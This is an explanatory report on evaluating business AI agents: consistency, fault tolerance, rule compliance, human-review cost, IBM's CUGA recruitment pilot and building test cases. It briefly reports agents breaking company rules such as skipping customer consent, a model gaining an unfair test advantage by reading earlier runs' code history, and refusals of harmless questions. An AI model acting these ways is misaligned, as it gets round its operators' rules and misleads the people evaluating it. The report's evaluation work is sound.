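| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra loses only 0.3 points when questions are repeated. It nearly always gets a question right every time or wrong every time, and most of its fall to 92.4% comes from variants it consistently gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model never answered correctly in six runs, and the rest from questions it answered correctly only some of the time. A company that only repeats identical test cases would therefore miss many failures caused by small changes to a request.

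The strict measure also magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single attempt and by 29.4 points on the strict measure. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 of those points.

The benchmark is only indirect evidence about agents, because each test is a single question and the models have no tools. The questions are unusually hard for models, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and these errors matter less for an agent that works through APIs. On families of questions without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. Companies don't get perfect consistency from their staff either. The people who tried the original questions answered 90.8% of them correctly.

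### Tolerance of faults

In most benchmarks, every page loads and every API call gets a response. Kara et al. built WAREX to introduce failures without changing the benchmark or the agent. It is a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the website. To simulate a network error, it waits ten seconds and then shows an error page instead of the real one. To simulate a server error, it returns code 500, the standard code for a fault on the website's side. A person who saw either error would probably refresh the page.

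The experiment ran GPT-4o on three benchmarks, each with a different harness. REAL consists of copies of popular websites, and WebVoyager uses live ones. Kara et al. also repeated the test with an added instruction to refresh the page when a temporary error occurs.

| Success rate | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network errors | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
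| Network errors, with the instruction | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server errors | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server errors, with the instruction | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, network errors eliminated 70% of the agent's successes and server errors eliminated 57%. The agent mostly gave up early, taking about 3 steps per task when it met errors, compared with 12.6 without them. The instruction recovered 39% of the loss from network errors and 52% from server errors. On WebVoyager, it recovered almost all of the loss. On REAL, it helped a little with server errors and not at all with network errors.

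These numbers are a poor guide to how much a current agent would lose. The WebArena agent was weak to begin with, passing about 82 of 660 tasks, while the best agents now pass more than 70% of the benchmark. A large part of the problem was in the harness and would be easy to fix, since one added instruction recovered so much. The experiment is more useful as a method, because a company can put the same kind of proxy in front of its own systems.

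Later results on faults are much better. Rabanser and colleagues gave tools a 20% chance of failing, through errors such as timeouts and rejected logins. They then divided each agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy, so a score of 1 means the faults did not lower accuracy. On the airline tasks, Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists scores of 0.95 or higher for 12 of 13 agents and 0.81 for the other. These agents call tools directly and receive error messages as text, which may be easier to handle than a web page that has disappeared.

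The same agents had more trouble with changes in wording. Their scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, and from 0.72 to 1.00 when the tools' data formats and naming changed. With only 26 tasks, small differences between agents don't mean much, but a company has good reason to test reworded requests as thoroughly as outages, because customers rephrase requests every day.

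Neither set of scores covers the risk that an agent will repeat an action that has already taken effect. Refreshing a page is harmless when the agent is only reading it, but if a payment times out after the bank has processed it, an agent that tries again may charge the customer twice. A company's fault tests should therefore include errors that arrive after an action has taken effect, and should check the final records for duplicates.

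### Obedience to rules

An agent can break a rule while completing a task. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent must get the customer's confirmation before it returns an order. Grading compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that returns the right item without asking can still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

Removing the rules from the agent's instructions lowered GPT-4o's pass rate on the retail tasks only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the tasks it passed. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and cancellations are harder to guess, the pass rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow a company's rules, especially if those rules are unusual.

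Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, grade the rules directly. The researchers work at IBM, which also wrote policy rules for the agent it took into recruitment. The 2026 revision of their benchmark has 375 tasks in three applications: GitLab, the administration side of WebArena's online shop, and SuiteCRM, which companies use to manage customer records. The tasks come with 3,057 rules in total, of six kinds:

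- **Consent.** Ask the user before an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer record.
- **Boundaries.** Stay within the permitted parts of the application.
- **Strict execution.** Do only what the task requires, and don't invent missing details such as an email address.
- **Hierarchy.** Put the organisation's rules above the user's wishes, and both above the task. If the organisation wants new code repositories to be private, the agent must keep them private even when a user asks for a public one.
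- **Security.** Protect sensitive data and ignore hostile instructions hidden in a page.
- **Error handling.** Report problems and missing information instead of carrying on.

The main measure is completion under policy (CuP). A task counts only if the agent completes it and breaks none of the rules attached to it:

CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0],

where T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 if it didn't, and Vₜ is the number of violations. The last term is 1 when there are no violations and 0 otherwise. An agent that refuses to act breaks few rules but completes nothing, so it gains nothing by being overcautious.

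Levy and colleagues tested three publicly available agents, all based on GPT-4o. In the first two columns of the table, an agent gets credit if any of three attempts succeeds. In the last column, it gets credit only if it succeeds and follows the rules in all three.

| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Completed under policy every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 5% |
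| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 3% |
| WebVoyager's agent | 12.8% | 10.3% | 2% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 3.3% |

On average, agents broke at least one rule in 38% of the tasks they completed. AgentWorkflowMemory completed the most tasks but failed to ask for consent 37 times, compared with 4 times for WorkArena-Legacy. WebVoyager's agent had the smallest gap between the two completion rates because it rarely got far enough into a task for the rules to apply. A company that only counted violations could mistake an ineffective agent for one that follows the rules.

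CuP also fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Some decline is unavoidable because each added rule is another one the agent can break. Many office workflows have far more than five rules.

The completion rates are far below those of current agents, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a new agent would break a company's rules. The consent check may also be too strict, because it compares the agent's question with a set message, and an agent that asks properly in its own words could fail.

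Some newer evidence suggests that agents are getting better at following rules. Rabanser and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for violations on τ-bench's airline tasks and found markedly fewer in the most recent models. Serious violations were rare. The most common type was an incorrect charge or refund, so a company that lets an agent move money still needs its own limits on amounts.

### Human review and cost

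A company can usually let an agent handle some cases alone and have people check the rest. It then needs to know how much checking would make the whole process reliable enough, and what that would cost.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work this out. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and most of its developers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. They tried it on one workflow, auditing hospital records. In a typical case, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, applies the medical standard and gives one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage.

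The method has three steps.

The company decides what counts as a correct piece of work. In the main analysis, the agent's verdict had to match the reference verdict. A company can add other conditions, such as requiring the agent to consult the right evidence.

**Choose the cheapest review policy.** In this workflow, a review policy is a confidence threshold. The company accepts verdicts at or above the threshold and sends the others to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

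R = c·a + (1 − c)·h,

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one that sends the fewest cases to review while still meeting the target. The researchers set a target of 76% and chose each system's threshold on 375 cases. Because a threshold tends to look better on the cases used to choose it, they required 81% at this stage.

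The researchers then fixed the threshold and tested the policy on 375 held-out cases. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. This protects the company from being misled by a lucky sample, which can also happen when it compares two agent versions.

GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, two of the 16 systems tested, were almost equally accurate working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Both qualified, but people had to review 39.2% of the held-out cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

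| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review, out of 375 | 147 | 111 |
| Accuracy of the accepted verdicts | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower confidence bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |

The two systems made about the same number of mistakes, but Sonnet 5 was better at giving its mistakes low confidence, so review caught more of them. To compare the confidence ratings, Chatrath and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This was 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4, where 0.5 would mean the ratings were useless. In that case, people would be reviewing a random selection, and either system would need just under half of its cases reviewed to reach 81%.

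The saving on reviews can outweigh the price of the agent. Suppose that a review costs $20 and that both systems cost $1 per case to run. A thousand cases would cost $8,840 with GPT-5.4 and $6,920 with Sonnet 5. Even if GPT-5.4 were free to run, its reviews alone would cost $7,840. These prices are invented, and the study didn't measure what a review costs.

Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate at 66.4%, and Qwen had the better confidence ratings, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%. Part of this gap may come from the available thresholds. When a system states only a few different confidence values, the company has few thresholds to choose from, and the lowest one that meets the target may send far more cases to review than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.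 For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

The held-out test also affected which systems qualified. GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate, at 75.7%, with a review rate of only 10.9%. Its measured reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but it didn't qualify because the lower bound was 72.5%. A company that looked only at measured reliability would have chosen it as the cheapest option.

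All these results depend on the assumption that reviewers get 90% of their cases right. No clinician reviewed any cases for the study. The true figure could be lower, because the cases sent to review are probably harder than average, and a reviewer who sees the agent's answer may be too ready to accept it. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%.

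The assumption also means that no system in the study could be more reliable than the reviewers. At a reliability target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of the cases. The 76% target is low for medical work, and a company that requires 95% reliability would need better reviewers as well as a better agent.

The experiment covered only one workflow, an audit that changes nothing in the hospital's systems, so a clinician can check the finished verdict before anyone acts on it. An agent that issues refunds or edits customer records may need approval partway through, and the answer affects what it does next. READY's mathematics allows for this, but the experiment didn't test it. Each system also handled each case only once, so the results don't show whether it would give the same verdict, with the same confidence, on another attempt.

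An agent whose confidence ratings are useful in one kind of work may not have useful ratings in another. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence ratings had become better at distinguishing successes from failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company that plans to use confidence ratings to decide what people review would have to test those ratings on its own cases.

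## What happened when IBM took a leading general agent into a recruitment business?

In 2025, IBM tested a general agent called CUGA (originally short for Computer Using Generalist Agent) on the work of its own recruiters. CUGA had led the published results on both WebArena and AppWorld. For the recruitment work, IBM wrote a domain suite, a set of test cases drawn from one organisation's workflow. CUGA therefore has scores on both the general benchmarks and one business's work, although changes in the model and tools make the scores harder to compare.

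### CUGA's record on the benchmarks

In *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent*, Marreed, Oved and colleagues (2025) describe building CUGA through repeated tests on WebArena. The first version passed 15% of a small sample of tasks. The developers studied the failures, changed the agent, retested it on the same sample and then moved to a larger one. The samples grew from 22 tasks to 44, 90, 190 and finally all 812, where CUGA passed 61.7%.

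The changes IBM describes are all to the harness. For example, IBM split the planning between a controller, which breaks a request into smaller jobs, and other components that carry out each job. It also added a component that explores a new website in advance and gives the planners a map of it.

Shlomov and colleagues report that CUGA, using GPT-4.1, reached a task goal completion (TGC) of 73.2% on AppWorld's normal set and 57.6% on its challenge set. Its scenario goal completion (SGC) was 62.5% and 48.2%, respectively. According to IBM Research's *Introducing CUGA*, the agent ranked first on AppWorld and second on WebArena at the time. Newer agents have since overtaken it on both.

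CUGA's developers didn't expect these results to settle whether it was ready for business use. Marreed and colleagues wrote that realistic benchmarks should reflect the systems, policies and needs of individual organisations. CUGA also passed only 35.4% of the WebArena tasks that need more than one site, a weakness that matters for office work.

### The recruitment pilot

IBM's consulting arm runs hiring for other companies, a form of business process outsourcing (BPO). Its recruiters use several personnel systems and reporting tools, and spend much of their time pulling figures, reconciling spreadsheets and preparing advice for hiring managers. A typical question is which source of candidates, such as LinkedIn or employee referrals, works best for a particular requisition (an approved request to fill a job).

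The consulting team had built a prototype agent using ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The prototype looked promising but couldn't handle 13 APIs from several systems. The team then turned to CUGA, which had just topped the general benchmarks. Those scores made CUGA a candidate, but IBM still had to find out whether it could do the recruitment work.

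The pilot began in mid-2025. Recruiters and analysts could ask questions in a chat window, and CUGA answered them with data from the 13 APIs. IBM restricted the agent in three ways:

- The APIs were read-only, so CUGA could look up figures but couldn't change a record.
- IBM switched off CUGA's browser to comply with its own governance rules.
- The software around the APIs removed or masked personal information.

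Answers came with a provenance panel that showed which APIs the agent had called, with what inputs, and how it had calculated the result. An analyst could use the panel to check a figure before sending it to a client.

These restrictions were sensible, but they removed much of what the benchmarks had tested. CUGA had used a browser to earn its WebArena score, and IBM switched the browser off for the pilot. Many AppWorld tasks require the agent to make changes, such as placing an order, which the pilot didn't allow. The AppWorld score was still relevant because it showed that CUGA could choose APIs and combine their results. However, neither benchmark tested whether CUGA understood recruitment data.

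Shlomov and colleagues describe a trial before deployment, although the title of their pilot paper refers to "enterprise production". When they wrote the paper, IBM was still considering whether to put the agent into full use.

### The BPO-TA suite

IBM's suite, BPO-TA (TA stands for talent acquisition), has 26 tasks based on questions analysts handle in practice. The inputs are fixed, so a change in the score should come from the agent rather than new data. For each task, the catalogue lists the APIs the agent should use, the reasoning needed to combine their results, and the number of calls.

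The suite has five kinds of tasks. Several tasks concern the service-level agreement (SLA), the standard of service IBM has promised a client. The SLA figure here is the percentage of candidates reviewed within an agreed time, such as 48 hours.

| Kind | Example | Expected work | API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | How is the SLA figure defined for this requisition? | Find the definition | 1 |
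| Join | Which sources provided the most candidates, and how well did they convert to hires? | Combine two sets of results by source | 2 |
| Loop | Which of these five skills hurt SLA performance? | Check each skill and keep the negative results | 5 or more |
| Provenance | Which models and datasets produced the SLA figure for Python? | Report where the figure came from | 2 |
| Request to decline | Who is the hiring manager, and how responsive is she? | Explain that the data isn't available | 0 |

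These tasks are short by the standards of general benchmarks. Twelve of the 26 need a single API call, whereas AppWorld's normal tasks take an average of 42.5. So any difficulty in BPO-TA more likely comes from knowing what to look up and what the figures mean than from carrying out a long series of actions.

The join in the table concerns requisitions similar to number 05958BR. CUGA has separate components for each stage of the work, and a correct run goes roughly as follows:

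1. A planner decides that the question needs both the number of candidates and the hiring results for each source.
2. Another component searches the list of APIs and picks the two that hold this information.
3. A coding component writes a short program that calls both APIs and matches the rows by the name of the source. The program runs in a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network.
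4. The planner checks the result, and CUGA writes the answer.

The expected answer covers the three sources with the most candidates.

| Source | Candidates | Hires | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 519 | 7 | 70% |
| Dice | 516 | 11 | 79% |
| GitHub | 468 | 10 | 77% |

Dice looks better than LinkedIn when candidate and hire numbers are combined, because it produced four more hires from almost the same number of candidates. An agent that called only the API for candidate numbers would rank LinkedIn first, and a recruiter who saw only that ranking could spend the client's money on the wrong site.

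The request about the hiring manager tests whether an agent recognizes a question it cannot answer. The full question is "Who's the hiring manager for 05959BR and how responsive is she?" None of the APIs holds information about hiring managers, so the correct response is to say so without calling any API. An agent could fail by inventing a name, or by presenting some other figure as a measure of the manager's responsiveness.

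The suite also includes questions that CUGA could answer if the user supplied a missing detail. If someone asks which source works best "for this job" without saying which job, the agent should ask for the requisition number. It should not ask for a number when no API can answer the question, because the user would supply it and still get no answer.

It isn't clear how many of the pilot's tasks were unsupported requests. The catalogue marks three of the 26 tasks as unsupported, but a classification in the same appendix lists seven, plus two about missing or invalid details, and uses task numbers up to 33. The count matters because most of CUGA's failures in the pilot were on unsupported requests.

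### Results of the pilot

CUGA achieved 87% accuracy on BPO-TA and averaged 11.2 seconds per question. Its first attempt was valid 78% of the time according to the results table (79% according to the text), compared with 62% for a basic ReAct agent.

The 87% figure can't come from a single run of the 26 tasks scored pass or fail, because 22 passes would be 84.6% and 23 would be 88.5%. It could be an average, since 68 passes across three runs would give 87.2%. But Shlomov and colleagues don't say how many runs they made, whether they gave partial credit, or which model they used for the suite.

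They tested two parts of the harness by removing them, a method known as ablation. One part checks an API's reply and, if something is wrong, repairs the plan and tries again. Removing it apparently lowered accuracy by 11 points. The other keeps track of intermediate results, such as a list of sources that a later step will need. Removing it lowered reproducibility by 15 points. The harness clearly mattered here too, but it is hard to know how precise these differences are without more detail about the runs.

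Recruitment staff liked the agent. In one example, an analyst asked which source to prioritise for requisition 05958BR, and CUGA combined two APIs and recommended LinkedIn. Analysts said this saved 20 to 30 minutes of comparing dashboards, but the paper reports no check of the recommendation itself. LinkedIn isn't an obvious choice, because in the suite's data for the same requisition, Dice had more hires and a higher acceptance rate. The pilot may have used different data or given more weight to other measures.

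The staff also said they trusted CUGA more because it declined requests it couldn't support, such as SLA figures by region. But in the tests, unsupported requests that combined several applications were the main source of failures, so CUGA evidently declined some unsupported requests and not others.

The larger business gains are mostly estimates. Shlomov and colleagues say that answering a question could take 2 to 5 minutes instead of about 20, which they describe as an improvement of about 90%. The saving would actually range from 75% at 5 minutes to 90% at 2 minutes. They based the estimates on simulated workflows and limited feedback from analysts, and didn't test them for statistical significance.

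They also project that the application could resolve 35% of candidates' enquiries through self-service and automate 25% of recruiters' workflow. The planned uses include scheduling and writing to candidates, which the pilot couldn't do because it could only read data. The projections therefore apply more to a future product than to the agent IBM tested.

Some of the reliability figures disagree as well. The share of test cases with consistent answers is about 90% in the text but about 95% in a table. According to the description of the set-up, every response includes a provenance record, but in the results only 95% do. The difference is small, but a company that needs to audit every answer would want to know what happened in the other 5%.

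Shlomov and colleagues concluded that benchmarks "are not enough". They wrote that AppWorld and WebArena had confirmed CUGA's general abilities, but that adoption depended on a test suite that reflected recruiters' real work and could be rerun to check for regressions. They thought policies, governance and human approval processes mattered as much as technical advances.

The pilot shows that IBM found the suite useful. The claim that adoption depended on the suite is still an opinion, though it deserves some weight as the considered judgement of people who did the work. It comes from one pilot inside the company that built the agent, and IBM hadn't yet adopted the agent fully. There was also no comparison project that tried to win over its users without a suite.

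### The effect of written policies

A year later, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) provided stronger evidence in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*. They ran CUGA on a 26-task version of the suite with different numbers of written policies. They used GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran each set-up three times.

| Set-up | Average tasks passed, out of 26 | Pass rate |
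|---|---|---|
| No policies | 12.0 | 46.2% |
| Two policies | 18.7 | 71.8% |
| Five policies | 20.3 | 78.2% |

Each policy is a piece of text that CUGA's software gives the model, which the researchers didn't retrain. Four of the five are what IBM calls playbooks, instructions that the software adds to the model's prompt when a request contains certain keywords or is close enough in meaning to a stored description. The fifth adds warnings to the descriptions of individual tools, which the model reads when it decides which one to call.

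| Policy | What CUGA did without it | What the policy explains |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the APIs | Asked for a requisition number, or called an unrelated API, when no API could answer | Which topics the APIs cover, and when to decline |
| Unreliable tools | Called tools that return errors or wrong data | Which 19 tools to avoid, and which 13 to use instead |
| Questions about several measures | Relied on a single summary, or confused two similar counts | Which API to use for each part of the question |
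| Averages and totals | Gave a total when the user wanted an average | How to calculate the average per requisition |
| Missing details | Asked for a requisition number that wouldn't have helped | How to tell an incomplete question from one that no API can answer |

The policy on averages fixed a mistake that any recruiter would notice. A user asks how many candidates "we usually get" for jobs like requisition 05959BR. Without the policy, CUGA answered 2,913, which is a total from one API covering 40 similar requisitions. The average is about 73.

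Another policy corrected CUGA's confusion between two counts of requisitions. When a user asked how many requisitions had been used to calculate the metrics, CUGA answered 40, the number of *similar* requisitions. The correct answer was 1,047, which was in a different API. Only someone who knew how IBM had produced its figures could be sure which count the user meant.

These two tasks and the five in which CUGA began to decline account for seven of the 8.3 tasks gained on average. The model could already call an API and divide one number by another. It lacked facts about this business that it couldn't have learned from shopping on a simulated website. After the researchers added the policies, CUGA didn't start failing any task that it had passed in every run without them, so the instructions to decline didn't make it refuse questions it had been answering reliably.

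The results show that written guidance can correct known mistakes, but they are less informative about how CUGA would handle new questions. The researchers wrote the policies to correct failures on the same 26 tasks that they then used to measure the improvement. The policies on averages and on questions about several measures are each credited with fixing just one task. The 78.2% pass rate may therefore not hold for what recruiters ask next.

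A fairer estimate would need held-out cases, which the people improving the agent don't see or tune against. CUGA's development on WebArena came closer to this, because each larger sample contained tasks the developers hadn't yet studied. CUGA's pass rate sometimes fell when they moved to a larger one.

Some of the policies would probably help with new questions. A list of topics that the APIs don't cover applies to any question about those topics, and a policy on averages would be useful because people are likely to ask for them often. But CUGA applies a playbook only when its software recognises the request as relevant. In one remaining failure, a user asked to see the details of a requisition, which CUGA should have declined to provide. The wording didn't trigger the policy on the limits of the APIs, and CUGA called an unreliable tool instead.

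It's also unclear whether the experiment tested strict enforcement of rules. CUGA's policy system includes strict controls. An "intent guard" blocks a forbidden request before the model can act on it, and a "tool approval" pauses the agent until a person agrees to a risky action. The main text describes the policy on the limits of the APIs as an intent guard, but the appendix, which gives the policy's settings, lists it as a playbook. If the appendix is right, all five policies in the experiment were guidance that the model could ignore.

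CUGA still failed the join task on candidate sources in every run, with or without policies. It gave details for LinkedIn but left out Dice and GitHub, the two sources that had produced more hires. Other failures involved garbled percentages and a question with several parts, and Shlomov and colleagues blamed one failure on the automated judge instead of the agent.

The starting score of 46.2% isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 87%. The later version added 19 unreliable tools that could mislead the agent to the pilot's 13 APIs, and some of the tasks were different. In the pilot, IBM had also attached notes about recruitment to the APIs and put standard definitions in the prompts, so the agent already had some of the knowledge that the policies later supplied.

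### Other models and a larger suite

Shlomov and colleagues also ran the suite with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table includes the number of tokens used. Tokens are the small units of text that models process, and vendors usually charge for them.

| Model | Without policies | With policies | Tokens without policies | Tokens with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 82.3% | 3.7 million | 6.6 million |
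| GPT-4.1 | 28.5% | 66.2% | 2.7 million | 8.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 6.2 million | 9.0 million |

All three models improved substantially. They also improved on a separate suite of 27 health insurance tasks, where GPT-OSS-120B went from 75% to 100%, GPT-4.1 from 70% to 96% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 81% to 96%. The benefit of written policies is therefore not limited to one model or to recruitment.

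The results with GPT-4.1 allow the closest comparison between the general benchmarks and this business. CUGA with GPT-4.1 had led AppWorld, completing 73.2% of the normal tasks and 57.6% of the challenge tasks. With the same model, it passed 28.5% of the recruitment suite without policies. The harness had changed in the meantime and the grading is different, so the gap doesn't measure only the difference between the two kinds of work. But a buyer who relied on the AppWorld score would have greatly overestimated how CUGA would do before anyone gave it policies explaining the business.

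The figures for GPT-OSS-120B don't match the experiment with two and five policies, which gave 46.2% and 78.2%. All the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of passes in 130 attempts, so they probably come from five runs of 26 tasks instead of three runs. That may not explain the whole difference, because the average of 82.3% is higher than the score in any of the three runs with five policies. Something else in the set-up may have changed.

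GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost level without policies, but GPT-OSS-120B was 13.8 points ahead with them. The researchers focused mainly on GPT-OSS-120B and may have written the policies around its particular mistakes, so its lead doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at following instructions. A company that switches models may also need to revise its policies.

The policies made the agent more expensive to run. Token use rose by 45% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for GPT-OSS-120B, and it more than tripled for GPT-4.1. But the agent also completed more tasks, so tokens per passed task rose less, by about 6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 40% for GPT-4.1. If a person has to redo every failed task, the policies could easily save more in labor than they add in token costs.

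IBM later expanded the suite to 45 tasks and 32 APIs. The 32 APIs match the 13 reliable and 19 unreliable tools in the earlier experiment. *TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) reports that CUGA with GPT-5.4 passed all 45 tasks. IBM's test cases for the suite also include some in which an API fails. In one, the tool that reports how far candidates have progressed is always down for maintenance, and the agent has to tell the user so. In another, a tool returns an error code with correct data, and the agent should use the data.

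A score of 100% is a large improvement, but it isn't clear what produced it. The newer model, written policies and changes to the harness could all have contributed. Levy and colleagues were studying a more efficient way for agents to choose tools, and they mention the score only to describe their training data, which came from CUGA's successful runs. They don't say whether CUGA used written policies or had to pass each task more than once.

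A general score can also underestimate how well an agent will handle a particular workflow. In the same paper, CUGA with GPT-5.4 passed only 29.2% of 24 AppWorld tasks that involve several apps. This is a small sample of difficult tasks, so it's a poor measure of the agent's overall ability. But a company that saw only this figure might have rejected an agent that could answer every question in the company's own suite.

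### IBM's case for starting with a general agent

IBM still favours adapting a general agent over building a separate one for each business. In the pilot paper, Shlomov and colleagues argue that a specialised agent usually takes three to nine months to develop, whereas a company can configure and test a general one in a few weeks. They estimate that this could cut development time by up to 90% and cost by up to 50%. IBM Research similarly tells developers that they can supply their tools, procedures and rules instead of designing an agent from scratch.

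These savings are projections, and the evidence for them is thin. Shlomov and colleagues say in one place that CUGA matched the accuracy of specialised agents and in another that it came close. They don't give the specialised agents' scores, so readers can't tell how large any gap was or whether both kinds of agent took the same test. They also don't break down the hours or money spent on either approach.

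The later experiment makes the argument more plausible, because CUGA gained more than 25 points from two written policies, without retraining or redesign. A company that built its own agent would have to supply the same facts about its APIs and averages, and also build everything else. The pilot team's own ReAct prototype had already failed to handle the 13 APIs.

But the estimate of a few weeks depends on having a good set of test cases. IBM learned which policies to write by seeing which of the 26 tasks CUGA failed, and someone who knew recruitment had to decide that the right answer was 73, not 2,913.

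## How is the work of real operators turned into test cases?

To build a suite like IBM's, a company has to learn the workflow from the operators who do it today and write it down in a form that can be checked. The company records their work, chooses which requests to test, prepares the data and has a second operator confirm each answer.

In an invented example, an accounts-payable clerk checks suppliers' invoices before the company pays them. The clerk may approve an invoice within 2% of its purchase order, the document in which the company agreed to buy the goods. For a $10,000 order, the clerk approves an invoice of $10,180, which is 1.8% over, but sends an invoice of $10,240 to a supervisor because it is 2.4% over.

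### Recording the work and choosing the cases

The company first logs what the clerk does over several weeks. For each invoice, the log should contain the request, the records the clerk opened, the decision and the reason. Interviews are quicker. Salesforce's *Meet SCUBA* describes a benchmark of 300 tasks based on interviews with administrators, sales representatives and service agents. But in interviews, people tend to leave out steps that have become habits. The clerk might explain the 2% rule and forget to mention checking whether the company has already paid the invoice.

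The next step is to group the requests by the decision they need. Invoices from one supplier may need different decisions, and some may test the same thing as another supplier's invoices. The invented company finds four types of request.

| Type of invoice | Example | Correct action | Number per 1,000 | Cost of one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2% of the order | $10,180 against $10,000 | Approve | 900 | $10 |
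| More than 2% over | $10,240 against $10,000 | Send to a supervisor | 70 | $240 |
| No purchase order | $2,000, with no order on file | Return to the buyer | 25 | $2,000 |
| Duplicate | A second copy of a paid $10,000 invoice | Reject | 5 | $10,000 |

Sending an ordinary invoice to a supervisor wastes about $10 of the supervisor's time, but paying a duplicate costs the full amount of the invoice. For every 1,000 invoices, an agent that sent all the ordinary ones to a supervisor would cost $9,000, while one that paid all the duplicates would cost $50,000. The company therefore samples invoices by both frequency and cost.

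A few weeks of logs won't contain every exception. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) recommends adding cases from incident reports and experts' lists of risks, so that the tests cover what has gone wrong before as well as what happens most often. Some exceptions arise partway through the work. In an invoice-matching task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the record of goods received changes after the task has begun, so an invoice that matched no longer does.

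The company also needs test cases with requests that the agent must refuse, such as a sales manager asking it to approve the $10,240 invoice without involving the supervisor. Each of these cases should have a close counterpart in which the agent should act, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes testing web search with both questions that needed a search and questions that the model could answer from memory.

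Test cases with duplicates also need innocent look-alikes. *kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) describes a purchasing investigation in which the records hide duplicate payments among innocent look-alikes, such as duplicates that staff had already caught and reversed. An agent loses points for reporting an innocent one. For the clerk, a good look-alike would be two genuine deliveries of the same goods at the same price.

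### Preparing the data

Each test case needs a copy of the records as they stood just before the clerk began. A copy made later might already show the $10,240 invoice as "with supervisor", which would give away the answer.

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks for *DuMateBench* from users' sessions with a commercial agent. They cut off each session just before the chosen request and removed all later messages and files. They restored files that had since been overwritten to their last version before the cutoff, and discarded a task if they couldn't recover an essential file.

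The company also has to specify the date and policy version for each test case. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that was processing a $45,000 invoice using an outdated written procedure. Current policy required the procurement department to review invoices over $25,000, but the procedure didn't mention this review for invoices under $50,000. If a test case doesn't specify which rule applies, two people can reasonably reach different answers.

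Every run should start from the same data, with nothing left over from earlier attempts. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from previous runs.

Removing personal data takes some care because the replacements have to preserve what the case tests. If the two copies of a duplicate invoice get different made-up supplier names, they are no longer duplicates. Names and account numbers can also appear in emails, file names and the grading code.

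In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built 281 tasks from employees' sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that carries out work on a computer. They replaced private names, accounts and services, had people review every task, and rejected any task they couldn't make safe without changing its meaning. They then audited all 281 again, including the files and grading code, and found no remaining personal or confidential data. Salapa instead invented all the data but kept the structure and typical errors of the real case.

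### Agreeing on the answer

The clerk's recorded decision is a good first draft of the expected result, but it may be wrong. Records of an agent's past work are no more reliable. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often don't know which runs succeeded, because privacy and compliance rules limit who can inspect them. So someone has to work out the correct result from the policy and the frozen data.

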